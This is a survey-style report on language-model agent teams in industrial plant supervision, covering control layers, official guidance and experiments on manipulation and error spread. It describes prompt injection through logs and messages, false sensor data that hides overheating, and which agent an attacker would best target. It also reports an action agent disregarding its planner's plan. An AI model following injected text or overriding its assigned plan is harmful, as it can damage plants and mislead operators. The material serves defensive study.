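# Teams of language-model agents in industrial supervision and their resistance to manipulation

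## Industrial supervision and the place of language models in it

Industrial supervision is the work of watching a running plant, diagnosing faults, and changing the plant's operating mode or its setpoints (target values for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow). Human operators do this from control rooms, while automatic equipment handles moment-to-moment regulation. Researchers are now using large language models for some of this work. They often use several at once, with one watching the alarms, another looking for the cause, and a third proposing a correction. A crew is a team of models with assigned roles that jointly supervise one plant.

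Language models are attractive for industrial supervision because they can interpret a temperature trend, an operating manual and last week's maintenance note together, which conventional automation cannot. They can also misread all three, and an outsider who supplies them with text or numbers may be able to manipulate them. The resulting damage depends on the agent team's position in the plant's control system and on the layers below it.

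### The layers of plant control

A plant might keep 2,000 litres of water at 70 °C in a tank for cleaning pipes. A thermometer and a level gauge monitor the water, and a 100-kilowatt heater and an inlet valve change its temperature and level. The plant state consists of the current measurements, the positions of the equipment and any active alarms.

A feedback loop keeps the water at its setpoint of 70 °C. Several times a second, it compares the thermometer reading with the setpoint and adjusts the heater. In the simplest version, the power is proportional to the gap, say 10 kilowatts per degree, so water at 65 °C gets 50 kilowatts and water at 69 °C gets 10. Real loops usually add terms for how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. The loop runs on a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a rugged industrial computer that repeats a short program without pause. The same program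 contains interlocks, fixed rules that block an action while a dangerous condition holds. Here, an interlock keeps the heater off whenever the water level is below the heating element.

The operator's supervisory system is above the controller. It shows the temperature on a screen, sounds an alarm at 75 °C, and lets the operator enter a new setpoint or switch the tank from holding to draining.

Engineers keep the safety system separate from all of this so that one fault cannot disable both the control and the protection. It has its own thermometer, logic and switch. If the water passes 85 °C, it trips the heater, meaning it cuts the power regardless of what the controller or the operator has ordered. It protects only against overheating. A setpoint of 95 °C causes a trip and some lost production, but a setpoint of 55 °C causes no trip and may leave the pipes dirty.

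Engineers commonly sort such equipment with the Purdue model, a numbered hierarchy that runs from field devices up to the company's business network. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical processes.

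| Level | What sits there | In the heated tank | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, level gauge, heater, valve | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC with the temperature loop and the interlock | Small pre-trained models, for instance to spot local anomalies |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator's screen, alarms, setpoint entry | Early signs of equipment trouble |
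| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Stored temperature history of every tank on the site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Orders, budgets, staffing | Workflow tools, including language models and AI agents |

According to the agencies, predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that has left the plant network. The agent teams in the research literature instead do the operator's job at levels 2 and 3, where a decision can become a new setpoint within seconds.

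### A slow supervisor above a fast loop

The usual reason for not letting the model run the heater itself, that it responds too slowly, is weak for this tank. At full power the heater warms the water by about 0.7 °C a minute, so the temperature would change by roughly a tenth of a degree while a model took ten seconds to reply. Other processes tolerate much less delay, and a language model is too slow for a control loop that has to react within milliseconds.

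Control engineers can prove mathematically that a well-designed control loop returns to its setpoint after a disturbance, and a loop with such a proof is called certified. A language model has no comparable guarantee, and it can give different outputs for identical inputs. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys work on language models in control systems and centers on one arrangement, in which the model acts as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and limits every few seconds or minutes while a fast certified loop keeps the plant stable. The paper notes that this division reflects what existing theory can prove, not a fundamental limit on where a model could be used.

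In their formulation the model chooses a set of parameters θ at moments t₁, t₂ and so on, and each choice stays in force until the next one arrives. Between those moments the fast loop computes the control input u from the plant's state x:

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ(tₖ))

For the tank, θ is the setpoint, x is the water temperature, and κ is the rule of 10 kilowatts per degree. (The full version covers many linked subsystems, each with delayed information about its neighbours.)

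The gain from writing it this way is that a language model's failings turn into problems that control engineers have handled for decades. A slow reply is a time delay. A failed call is a lost data packet, after which the old setpoint simply remains. Output in discrete tokens amounts to rounding. A hallucination, meaning a plausible but wrong output, becomes an error term δ on top of the ideal choice θ*, so that θ = θ* + δ. If the loop's response to its parameters has a maximum steepness L, then

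change in control input ≤ L × |δ|

For the tank's loop, L is 10 kilowatts per degree. A setpoint error of 5 degrees therefore changes the heater power by at most 50 kilowatts, and the water settles near the wrong temperature instead of heating or cooling without limit.

This is reassuring only as far as its assumptions hold. Du and Chan present the argument as a design template, not a theorem, and they name the widespread lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The template also needs large errors to be improbable. For every size ε, the chance that |δ| exceeds ε must stay below some known bound, and Du and Chan acknowledge that very large errors may be less rare than one would like. A bound that engineers estimate from ordinary operation gives little protection against an attacker, who chooses δ rather than drawing it at random. A hard limit on permissible setpoints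 would still work against an attacker, which is one reason for putting a gate (a rule-based or physics-based check outside the agents) between a crew and the plant.

### Agents, and three ways to reach a wrong action

In this report, an agent is a language model that receives plant information and messages and can call tools, send messages or propose actions. CISA and its partners use the word more broadly, for any software that uses AI to make decisions and start actions, and equipment makers apply it to controllers that contain no language model.

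An agent's behavior depends on the role prompt and tools that engineers give it. The role prompt is standing text that sets out the agent's task and limits, for example that it should diagnose tank alarms but not change setpoints. The model usually follows the prompt, but nothing forces it to, so a role prompt is a much weaker restraint than an interlock. The agent uses its tools through tool calls, which are structured requests in the model's output that ordinary software carries out, such as a request to fetch the last hour of temperatures or write a new setpoint. The agent can act directly on the plant only through these tools, so an agent with read-only tools cannot move a valve, though it can still mislead an operator.

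Two kinds of manipulation recur in this literature, prompt injection and false data injection. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. It is possible because the role prompt, the operator's question and a retrieved log entry all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. In false data injection, an attacker falsifies measurements so that the plant's estimated state differs from its true state.

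Suppose the water in the tank is at 80 °C when it should be at 70 °C. The agent may have raised the setpoint by mistake, with no adversary involved, because it mixed up two tanks or misread a trend. Alternatively, the agent may have been manipulated. In that case, every reading was correct, but an outsider's text reached the agent through a message or stored document and led it to raise a setpoint it would otherwise have left alone.

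An attacker could also leave the setpoint alone and make the thermometer read 10 degrees low. The control loop then holds the reading at exactly 70 °C while the actual temperature is 80 °C. The agent reports that all is well, which is the correct conclusion from the false data it receives. The alarm at 75 °C stays silent because it uses the same thermometer. The safety system has its own thermometer but does not act below 85 °C. A sensor that had drifted would produce the same situation without an attacker.

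These cases need different remedies. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes of its own, but false readings will still mislead it unless it notices an inconsistency, such as the heater drawing more power than a tank at 70 °C needs. Tighter control over who can write to an agent helps against manipulation but doesn't help a confused agent. A limit on setpoints catches bad orders caused by either confusion or an attacker, but it doesn't help in the thermometer case, where no bad order is given.

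### How far deployment has gone

In *Hybrid AI and LLM-Enabled Agent-Based Real-Time Decision Support Architecture*, González-Potes, Martínez-Castro and colleagues (2026) describe in detail a system they built at a VivaWild Beverages plant. It supervises the plant's clean-in-place runs, which circulate rinse water, alkaline solution and sanitiser through the equipment without dismantling it.

Most of the supervision there involves no language model. Rule-based programs, which the team also calls agents, compare temperature, flow and other variables with the limits for each cleaning stage, label the situation normal, warning or critical, and raise the alarms. They are designed to do this within a tenth of a second. Other software translates readings into words, so that 67.3 °C becomes "Temperature: Optimal". A language model running on local hardware uses these translated records to answer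 operators' free-form questions, such as why the flow is lower than usual. The model has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes a second or two to answer, and has read-only access. The design allows the rule-based supervisor to send emergency stops to the controllers, but during the evaluation the whole system only gave advice.

The system monitored 24 complete runs in six months, and the researchers chose three for analysis: a normal one, one with mild warnings and one with sustained deviations. During the alkaline wash, the process stayed within its limits for the whole stage in the normal run, 75% of the time in the run with mild warnings, and almost none of the time in the run with sustained deviations. The labels agreed with the process limits about 98% of the time in that stage. Because the labels and the limits are both rules over the same measurements, this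 agreement shows that the rules are consistent with each other but gives no information about the language model. In the final rinse of the run with sustained deviations, the label changed about ten times a minute, and the team concluded that it needed smoothing.

The evidence for the language model consists of spot checks, in which the researchers compared figures in selected answers with the logs and found a median error below 3%. Operators asked the system thousands of questions over the six months, but the team left measuring the hallucination rate across them for future work. The checks covered figures such as averages and counts, and an answer can give the correct flow but identify the wrong pump as the cause of a problem.

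Elsewhere AI does write to live controllers, but the best-publicised cases use reinforcement learning rather than language models. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose numerical control moves. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that such a controller ran autonomously for four years at the Japanese company ENEOS. It worked within rule-based limits, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. Aramco and the equipment maker Yokogawa commissioned several reinforcement-learning agents on a gas-treatment unit in Saudi Arabia. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that these agents act through the plant's control system and have cut steam and amine consumption by 10–15%, according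 to the companies' own figures. Neither case tells us much about prompt injection, because these controllers read no text.

Products that use language models mostly give advice, and nearly all public information about them comes from the vendors. Honeywell says its assistant for control-room operators gave warnings 5 to 10 minutes ahead of alarms in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies (Automation World, *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology*, 2026). Emerson has announced five agents for power and water plants, with a launch in autumn 2026, that monitor equipment, sort floods of alarms and recommend actions (Automation World, *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents*). ControlRooms, a company in Austin, launched a system of four cooperating agents for chemical plants in September 2026. Its anomaly detection uses models of process variables rather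 than text, so a product described as "multi-agent" is not always a team of language models.

Siemens's agent instead checks existing control logic and builds new control modules during engineering projects. It sends no commands to a running plant, but a mistake missed in review would end up in the controller's program.

TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* describes the current use of such agents as more coordination than control, with limited adoption in production. Companies struggle to verify outputs that vary between runs and to meet qualification standards. This fits the announcements above. Some language-model agents may still have write access to working controllers without any public report of it, because plant owners have little reason to publish such details.

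### The official position

In their December 2025 guidance, the agencies write that systems such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI can fabricate plausible but false information. Safety here has its engineering sense, the prevention of physical harm to people and property. Bypassing the tank's high-temperature trip would clearly be a safety decision, while raising the tank's setpoint from 70 to 72 °C probably would not. Much of what a crew does falls between the two.

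The agencies hold people responsible for functional safety whatever tools they use. They advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they highlight systems that directly influence control, where a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also warn that oversight can weaken, because staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need when it fails, and false alarms add to their workload. The agencies therefore recommend training and failsafes that return the process to conventional automation or manual operation. Their guidance includes no measurements of how well human approval works.

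The agencies list prompt injection among the risks specific to AI, and their advice on network design is indirectly relevant to it. They prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system without giving the system standing access to the plant. A team that only advises can work within this design, but one that issues setpoints needs a path into the control network, which conflicts with it. Owners may still build such a team, since the guidance is voluntary.

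Government agencies have since issued similar warnings. On 19 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, CISA, the FBI and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write exploitation scripts for Siemens S7 controllers, which threatens the layer beneath any team of agents. In October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, the US National Security Agency told owners of national-security and defence systems that AI in operational technology brings new attack surfaces, and urged them to verify every user, device and communication continuously.

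## How the work is divided into roles

A team of agents that can change setpoints needs rules for which agent may read the logs, which may move a valve and which may refuse an action. Researchers have divided the work by level in the plant's hierarchy, by stage of a decision, by control loop and by rank. The division matters for safety because it determines how much a confused or manipulated agent can do before something stops it.

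Nearly all the published results come from laboratory rigs and simulations. The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1-mini, were small or are now old, so current models would probably have higher success rates in the same roles.

### By level: a manager over operators

In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) put a manager agent over several operator agents on a physical production system at the University of Stuttgart. The system moves separate workpieces between stations, so it is more like a factory line than a chemical plant.

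Suppose a user asks for a white plastic cylinder from storage. The manager agent draws up a plan and posts a subtask for the storage station in the event log, a time-stamped list of everything that happens on the line. The agents also use this log to communicate. Ordinary software turns sensor signals into sentences and adds them to the log, for example when a sensor detects a carrier at the entrance of a conveyor. The storage station's operator agent receives only the log entries that concern its station. Its prompt also contains a role description, a list of the station's sensors and actuators, the functions it may call and a standard operating procedure. The agent returns a short reason and one function call, such as running the conveyor forward for 13 seconds, and the station carries it out. A third agent summarises the log for the user.

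The same signal means different things at different levels. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 means "motor on" for the conveyor, the start of a transport for the station and the start of a logistics task for the planner. The software therefore describes each change differently for each agent.

The main restriction on a Stuttgart operator agent is its function list, which covers only its own station. No other agent or program checks its command before the conveyor starts. Vyas and Mercangöz (2024), in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*, pointed out this gap and built their own design around closing it.

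To test the agents' choices, Xia and colleagues had a person operate the line by hand and turned the records into 100 test cases, each with a full prompt and the expected command. The standard procedure covered 68 of the cases, and the other 32 involved events it did not mention. The table gives the share of the agents' commands that matched the expected ones.

| Model | Covered by procedure | Unexpected events | All cases | All cases after fine-tuning |
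|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 41% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 87% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 53% | 3% | 37% | 96% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 63% | 69% | 65% | 97% |

GPT-4o followed the written procedure perfectly but did badly on unexpected events, scoring 41%, and these events are the main reason to use a language model. The score may somewhat understate its performance, because each answer had to match a single reference command, and human raters gave its reasons on those events an average of 4 out of 5 for plausibility.

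The results in the last column are less impressive than they look. The team fine-tuned the models (trained them further on examples of the task) on the project's own fixed dataset, apparently the same 100 cases that it then used for testing. The models would therefore have already seen the events that were meant to be unexpected.

The test also scored single steps. At 81% per step, a ten-step job would finish without a wrong command about one time in eight if the errors were independent. The paper gives no success rate for whole jobs, so it doesn't show how well the manager and the operators work together. Xia and colleagues conclude that a system below 100% is not reliable enough to control equipment directly, and suggest that it propose actions for a person to approve.

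Xia's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), generalises the design. The engineer's prompt template counts as instruction, and whatever arrives while the plant is running counts as data. The convention is sensible for the surrounding software, but the model still receives both as one text, so prompt injection remains possible. Xia lists as one of the approach's limits that safety-critical conditions still require human intervention.

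### By stage: propose, check, try again

Vyas and Mercangöz, at Imperial College London, split a single decision into steps. Their 2024 test used a small heater board. For 40 minutes, the heater had to switch on below 25 °C and off above 27 °C.

An operator agent reads the temperature and the heater's current state and returns 1 for heating or 0 for cooling. A validator agent checks the answer against the switching rule. If the answer is wrong, a reprompter agent revises it and the validator checks it again. With GPT-3.5, the operator was right in 254 of 423 decisions, and the other two agents corrected 107 of the 169 errors, which raised accuracy from 60% to 85%. With GPT-4o, the operator was right at the first attempt in 552 of 554 decisions.

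Any thermostat can do this job, and the validator can't check anything without the thermostat's rule. The experiment still illustrates the effect of delay. GPT-4 reached 96% accuracy after retries but made only 128 decisions in the 40 minutes, about one every 19 seconds. The previous command stayed in force while the model worked. With GPT-4, the temperature was outside the range for 1,337 of the 2,400 seconds, compared with 949 for GPT-3.5, which was wrong far more often. Some time outside the range was unavoidable, because the rule switches the heater only after the temperature has crossed a limit.

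In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), Vyas and Mercangöz applied a similar loop to two harder tasks. The first was to find a way back from a fault through a finite state machine, a list of operating modes and the permitted moves between them. For the heated tank, the machine might allow a move from "overheated" to "draining", then to "refilling" and then to "holding", but not directly from "overheated" to "holding". The action agent reads the list and proposes a path. A simulation step follows the path, and if a move is not on the list, the agent tries again.

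The researchers generated 20 random machines at each of several sizes, up to 25 modes and 300 permitted moves. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid path within five retries, usually in two to four seconds. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters did so for only 30% of the largest machines, and it often proposed paths that the loop had already rejected. Standard graph-search software would solve all of these puzzles exactly, and the shortest paths averaged only two or three moves. The result shows that the two GPT models can follow a list of permitted moves, which is necessary but far from sufficient for fault recovery.

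The second job was continuous control. The agents set the power of two small heaters to hold their average temperature at a target while a fan cooled one of them. Vyas and Mercangöz compared the agents with a PID controller, the usual fuller version of the heated tank's feedback loop. They call the performance similar, but PID had lower error. On the real hardware, the mean error over time was 1.03 with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with PID. In simulation, it was 0.62 with GPT-3.5, 0.82 with GPT-4o and 0.21 with PID.

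The simulation favored the language models because the researchers paused the simulated heaters while the agents worked. On the real board, the heaters kept running during an average delay of 34 seconds, so the readings in the prompt went out of date. This caused more retries and further delay. The models also made elementary physics mistakes, such as ignoring heat loss. In one series of forecasts, the predicted temperature after 30 seconds was 3.3 degrees too high, although the true temperature had changed by only about half a degree.

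The general framework includes a fallback that takes over when no proposal passes the checks. In the experiments, however, the software stopped after a fixed number of attempts and used the last path, or the best heater command so far, even if it had failed validation. This matters more for safety than the error figures, because the validator could delay a bad command but not prevent its use.

Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, gave the check a real veto and took most of the roles away from language models. Their more realistic test plant is a simulated chemical reactor whose cooling surface gradually fouls, so that it removes less and less heat. One decision there goes through the following steps:

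1. A monitoring program compares the measurements with normal operation, detects the deviation and passes on the type of fault.
2. The planning agent, a language model, reads the fault and an extract from a database of the plant's equipment, operating modes and limits. It chooses the mode that the plant should move to.
3. The action agent, also a language model, reads that choice and the relevant limits. It emits new setpoints for temperature, liquid level and inlet flow.
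4. A digital twin, a computer model of the plant, predicts what those setpoints would do.
5. A rule-based program approves the setpoints or rejects them with a list of violated limits.
6. After a rejection, another component turns the list into feedback for the next attempt. When the attempts run out, a fixed fallback takes over.

PID loops carry out the approved setpoints, as they would for a human operator. In the fouling case, the approved action was to feed the reactor more slowly, which made it produce less heat and less product.

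The number of "agents" in a system can be a poor guide to how many language models it contains. Vyas and colleagues call all six components agents, though only the planner and the action agent always use a language model. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) names three roles, an observer, an optimizer and a critic, but its system uses a language model in only one step, between a structured observation and a rule-based check.

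The researchers ran each fault ten times with each of two small models, on the reactor and on a simulated mixing unit with four tanks.

| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure, clogging or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing unit: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
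| Reactor: degraded pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

(The paper's totals for the mixing unit are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, perhaps because they include ten fault-free runs per model.)

A reactor run counted as a failure whenever the fallback had to take over, even if the plant kept operating safely. The scores therefore measure how often the language models were useful, and a low score doesn't imply an unsafe plant. The test also assumed that the monitoring program had already identified the fault correctly, which is often the hardest part in a real plant.

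Two of GPT-4o-mini's failures arose in different roles. With the degraded pump, the planner had chosen a mode that avoided the main pump. The action agent also had information about the fault, but it reconsidered the choice and switched the main pump on anyway. Of its 184 commands to switch equipment on, 71 were unnecessary. With the faulty sensor, the planner caused the failure by choosing a bypass that the plant did not need, and the action agent carried out the plan without error. A more obedient action agent would have helped only in the first case.

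Retries did not reliably repair such errors. When the cooling valve was stuck, none of GPT-4o-mini's runs that needed a retry ended in an acceptable proposal, even though the feedback named the violated limits. A veto limits the harm when a model misunderstands a fault, but it does not correct the misunderstanding.

A complete run took 33 to 41 seconds on average in the mixing unit and 43 to 52 seconds in the reactor. A single call to a model took two or three seconds, and most of the remaining time went to database queries, simulation, checks and retries. Vyas and colleagues consider these delays acceptable for slow supervision.

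### By control loop: selectors settle the conflicts

Control engineers have long divided plants in another way, with one controller for each variable and a fixed rule for resolving conflicts between them. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, replace each controller with a language-model agent. Each agent receives the context of its own loop, such as the controlled variable, setpoint and priority. An orchestrator combines the agents' requests using selectors, which pass on either the smallest input (a minimum selector) or the largest (a maximum selector).

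Their test case is the ventilation of a dairy barn. The lecture slides *Advanced PID control as agents for the future* (Skogestad, 2025) work through such a barn with ordinary PID controllers and no language model. Running the fan faster removes more carbon dioxide but also more heat. The fan should preferably run at 50%. The barn should stay above 5 °C and below 1,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, and if it can't do both, air quality comes first. Freezing is worse than stale air, so the 0 °C limit overrides the 1,000 ppm limit. Air above 3,000 ppm makes the cows sick, so that limit overrides all the earlier ones. A final rule speeds up the fan when the barn gets warmer than 20 °C.

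Let T5, T0 and T20 be the fan speeds that the three temperature agents request, and C1000 and C3000 the speeds that the two carbon dioxide agents request. Then

fan speed = max( min( max( min(50, T5), C1000 ), T0 ), C3000, T20 )

The innermost request has the lowest priority. The requests in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Requested fan speed | Cold night | Extreme cold |
|---|---|---|
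| T5 (stay above 5 °C) | 20% | 0% |
| C1000 (stay below 1,000 ppm) | 35% | 60% |
| T0 (stay above 0 °C) | 100% | 15% |
| C3000 (stay below 3,000 ppm) | 0% | 25% |
| T20 (stay below 20 °C) | 0% | 0% |
| **Resulting fan speed** | **35%** | **25%** |

On the cold night, taking the minimum of 50 and 20 gives 20, and taking the maximum of 20 and 35 then gives 35. The remaining agents leave it unchanged. The barn cools further, and a separate controller starts the heater at 4 °C. In the extreme cold, the 0 °C agent cuts the speed from 60% to 15%, and the 3,000 ppm agent then raises it to 25%.

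If the 5 °C agent malfunctions on the cold night and requests an arbitrary speed between 0 and 100%, the fan still runs at between 35% and 50%, because the other requests and the default keep it in that range. If the 3,000 ppm agent malfunctions instead and requests 100%, the fan runs at full speed and the barn freezes. Nogueira and Skogestad claim that the orchestrator resolves every conflict between constraints deterministically, whatever the language models produce. This is valuable, but it doesn't ensure that the winning request is correct, so an attacker would do best to target the highest-priority agent.

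The barn test covered four days with conditions from different seasons. The operator agents ran Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a single consumer graphics card without an internet connection. They made a decision every five minutes, for a total of 1,152 rounds. Nogueira and Skogestad tried one orchestrator that followed fixed rules and another that used the language model Claude and ran on a slower cycle. The rule-based version supports the guarantee more clearly, because an orchestrator that uses a language model can also make mistakes.

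The main reported result is an auditable record, with a written reason for each decision that can go into the operating logbook. PID controllers and selectors can already run such a barn, so this record may be the agents' main benefit. A written reason can help an operator, but it doesn't prove that the model chose the speed for that reason.

### By rank: a nuclear control-room crew

NRT-Bench, a benchmark with a simulated nuclear control room, uses a crew of five agents modeled on a human hierarchy: a senior reactor operator, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. In a real plant, the senior reactor operator directs the shift, the reactor and turbine operators control their parts of the plant, and the field operator handles equipment outside the control room. An adviser monitors safety without working the controls. The benchmark's purpose is to run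 attack experiments on this crew.

Rank alone would be a weak protection, because whoever persuades the senior operator has persuaded the crew. The benchmark therefore also gives each action an authority class, a level that fixed rules assign and that decides what approval the action needs. The class depends on the action and on the condition of the plant:

| Action on a safety subsystem | Normal operation | Abnormal operation | Emergency |
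|---|---|---|---|
| Minor adjustment | L2 | L3 | L4 |
| Bypass | Denied | Denied | Denied |

A small change to the flow of a backup cooling pump is an L2 action during normal operation. If the same agent requests the same change during an emergency, it is an L4 action, because the plant may now depend on that pump. No agent can approve disconnecting the subsystem entirely, and the agents cannot make it permissible by arguing among themselves.

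The CISA guidance on safety decisions does not define where the boundary lies for small adjustments. Authority classes set out that boundary in a table that engineers can inspect and dispute before the plant runs. But the rules depend on whether the plant is in normal operation or in an emergency, and wrong information about this could lower an action from L4 to L2, whether it came from an agent or the instruments. Stricter approval can also be slow, and in an emergency a delayed correction may do more harm than a hasty one.

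### Context, permissions and the final say

All these designs restrict what an agent knows, what it can do or whether its decision is final, but they differ in how much they rely on each restriction. Xia and colleagues rely mostly on context and permissions. Each operator agent sees the events and can call the functions of one station, and within those limits its decisions are final. Nogueira and Skogestad narrow the context to a single loop and let the selectors make the final decision. In the 2026 workflow a rule-based program decides, and in the nuclear crew the authority classes bar every rank from some actions.

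A narrow context gives an agent less to misread and gives outsiders fewer places to plant text, but it does not reliably prevent mistakes. The action agent that switched on the degraded pump had received the right plan and did not follow it. The division of roles that limits an agent's mistakes may also keep it from detecting a false measurement. An agent that sees only the barn's temperature, for example, cannot notice that the reading conflicts with the heater's power use.

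Permissions are firmer, since software enforces them regardless of what the model has read. But a permitted function can still do damage if given a bad value, such as a conveyor run time that is far too long or a setpoint 20 degrees too high.

A final check can catch such a value. How much it protects the system depends on whether it can block the command, as the 2025 heater experiments illustrate, and on whether it uses information that the agents could not have distorted. For a crew with write access, an independent check that can block commands is probably worth more than dividing the roles more finely.

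### A team against a single agent

It is unclear whether several agents supervise a plant better than one. A fair test would compare a team with a single agent on the same faults, giving the single agent the same model, information, tools, external checks and time as the whole team. There appears to be no such test for industrial plant supervision.

Of the designs here, the 2024 heater experiment comes closest to testing whether a team outperforms a single agent, because it measured the operator's answers before and after the other two agents intervened. But the validator added a rule-based check and the reprompter added extra attempts, so one agent with the same check and number of attempts might have reached the same 85%. The 2026 study compared two models inside one workflow, Xia and colleagues compared models on single steps, and Nogueira and Skogestad compared two orchestrators. MICA,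 an industrial assistant with five specialised agents, guides workers through jobs such as assembly and maintenance. Even a clear advantage for its team would not settle whether a team is better at changing setpoints in a running plant.

The claim that teams outperform single agents comes largely from other fields. Pajak et al. (2025), who used several agents to weigh economic against environmental goals in a simulated gas–oil separation plant, write that multi-agent systems may surpass single agents in accuracy and complex problem-solving. They cite a comparison from software development between ChatDev, a team of agents, and GPT-Engineer, a single agent. Agents that write software can run their program, see it fail and try again with almost no consequences, whereas agents supervising a plant can do so only in a digital twin, and only for faults that the twin can reproduce.

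A team also adds errors that a single agent would not make. The planner and another agent can disagree because they run in separate calls, whereas choosing the wrong pump is a mistake a single agent could have made too. Each handover also takes time, during which the plant keeps changing.

The best argument for using a team may be that it can separate outside text from write access, whether or not it improves accuracy. One agent can read maintenance notes and operators' messages without write access, while another proposes setpoints without seeing the raw text. A single agent doing both jobs must handle outside text and have write access. The separation still depends on the message passed between the two agents, since a misleading note can survive in the first agent's summary.

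## How messages between agents spread errors

A second agent can catch a misleading summary only if it has something to compare the summary with. Suppose one agent supervising a heated tank writes "the tank is at 60 °C", and another reads this and raises the setpoint. Before acting, the second agent would need to know who supplied the figure, which thermometer it came from, when it was measured, and how far off it could be. Whether it can find this out depends on the channel between the two agents.

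### Four channels

Each agent on the Stuttgart line can trace sensor entries in the shared event log to a signal and a time. But it subscribes only to its own station's entries, so it never sees entries from other stations that might contradict them.

A typed message bus carries messages with fixed fields, such as sender, quantity, location, time and value, and rejects any message with a missing or malformed field. The bus can fill in the sender field, which stops one agent from posing as another. It checks only the form of a message, so it accepts a false temperature that is correctly formatted.

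In a common dialogue, every agent reads everything the others have written. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a common dialogue to simulate the human crews of two nuclear accidents. Sharing all messages makes contradictions easier to notice, but it also means that a false statement reaches the whole crew at once.

In a chain, each agent takes the previous agent's output as fact. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted false figures at the start of such chains, with no checks at the handoffs. The next agent used the false figure in a calculation, and a later one turned the result into prose. The error escaped detection 24.6% of the time at the first handoff and 48.3% at the second. Their chains produced written conclusions, not control actions, but a team of agents that turns readings into a diagnosis and then into a plan goes through similar steps.

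| Channel | Sender | Evidence | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log with subscriptions | Reliable if software writes the entry | Sensor entries lead back to a signal | Usually missing |
| Typed message bus | Required field, which the bus can fill in | Available if the format requires a reference to the reading | Available if the format has a field for it |
| Common dialogue | Visible in the transcript | Only what the speaker quotes | Only what the wording conveys |
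| Chain | Clear from the order of the agents | Missing unless the reader also receives the measurements | Lost unless each agent passes it on |

### GridAnchor: false claims in a chain

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) studies a chain of three agents that runs a simulated rural electricity grid. The grid has 99 nodes (connection points), many wind farms, and batteries in six zones. Its main problem is high voltage. Without control, at least one node leaves the permitted range of 95–105% of nominal voltage in 31% of the 15-minute time steps.

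In each step, a forecaster predicts the load and the available renewable power at every node. A state estimator combines the forecast with measurements, including voltage readings from only 16 nodes, and estimates the voltage at every node. A dispatcher reads both messages and decides how fast the batteries charge and how much renewable power to curtail (switch off) in each zone. It also states the highest voltage it expects and the total power it is curtailing.

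Only the dispatcher is a language model. It has 0.83 million parameters, about 8,000 times fewer than the model in the beverage plant, and a vocabulary of 31 symbols, mostly digits and field labels. It learned by imitating an optimiser that had access to the true state of the grid. It can get numbers wrong, but nobody can persuade it with an argument, so the results apply to numerical errors and not to teams of agents that discuss a fault in prose.

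Bahi and Masrur define a claim as a value together with the agent that gives it, the type of quantity, the location and the time. The claims carry no statement of uncertainty. A claim is false, or in their term a "cyber-physical hallucination", if

|v − v*| > ε

where v is the claimed value, v* is the true value and ε is a tolerance. For voltages, the tolerance is one percentage point, so a claim of 103% is false if the true voltage is 101.5%. An action counts as false if it breaks a device limit, leaves the voltage outside the range when a safe action was available, contradicts the dispatcher's own stated figures, or is unreadable. The measurements themselves can be correct in all these cases, unlike in false data injection.

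One agent's false claim can cause later agents to make false claims. The simulator tests for this by rerunning an agent with the true inputs. If the agent's false claim disappears, it was propagated from upstream. A cascade is the set of propagated false claims caused by one original false claim, and it reaches the plant if the executed action is false. Operators of a real grid could not run this test because they would not know the true inputs.

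The researchers then injected errors such as wrong units, swapped nodes, outdated values and slow drifts, each lasting one to four time steps. Only 3 of the 257 error episodes in the forecaster or the estimator led the system to execute an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions began with the dispatcher. In the worst case, a unit error in its message pushed seven nodes above the limit, the highest to 106.7%, although every measurement was correct and no agent reported a problem.

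Few upstream errors got through, possibly because the dispatcher reads forecasts for whole zones, which dilute an error at one node, and because it learned from an optimiser that kept a small safety margin. Forecast errors still caused 37% of its false messages in runs without injected errors, though most of its false messages misstated the curtailed power and did not contain an unsafe action.

### Checking claims against physics

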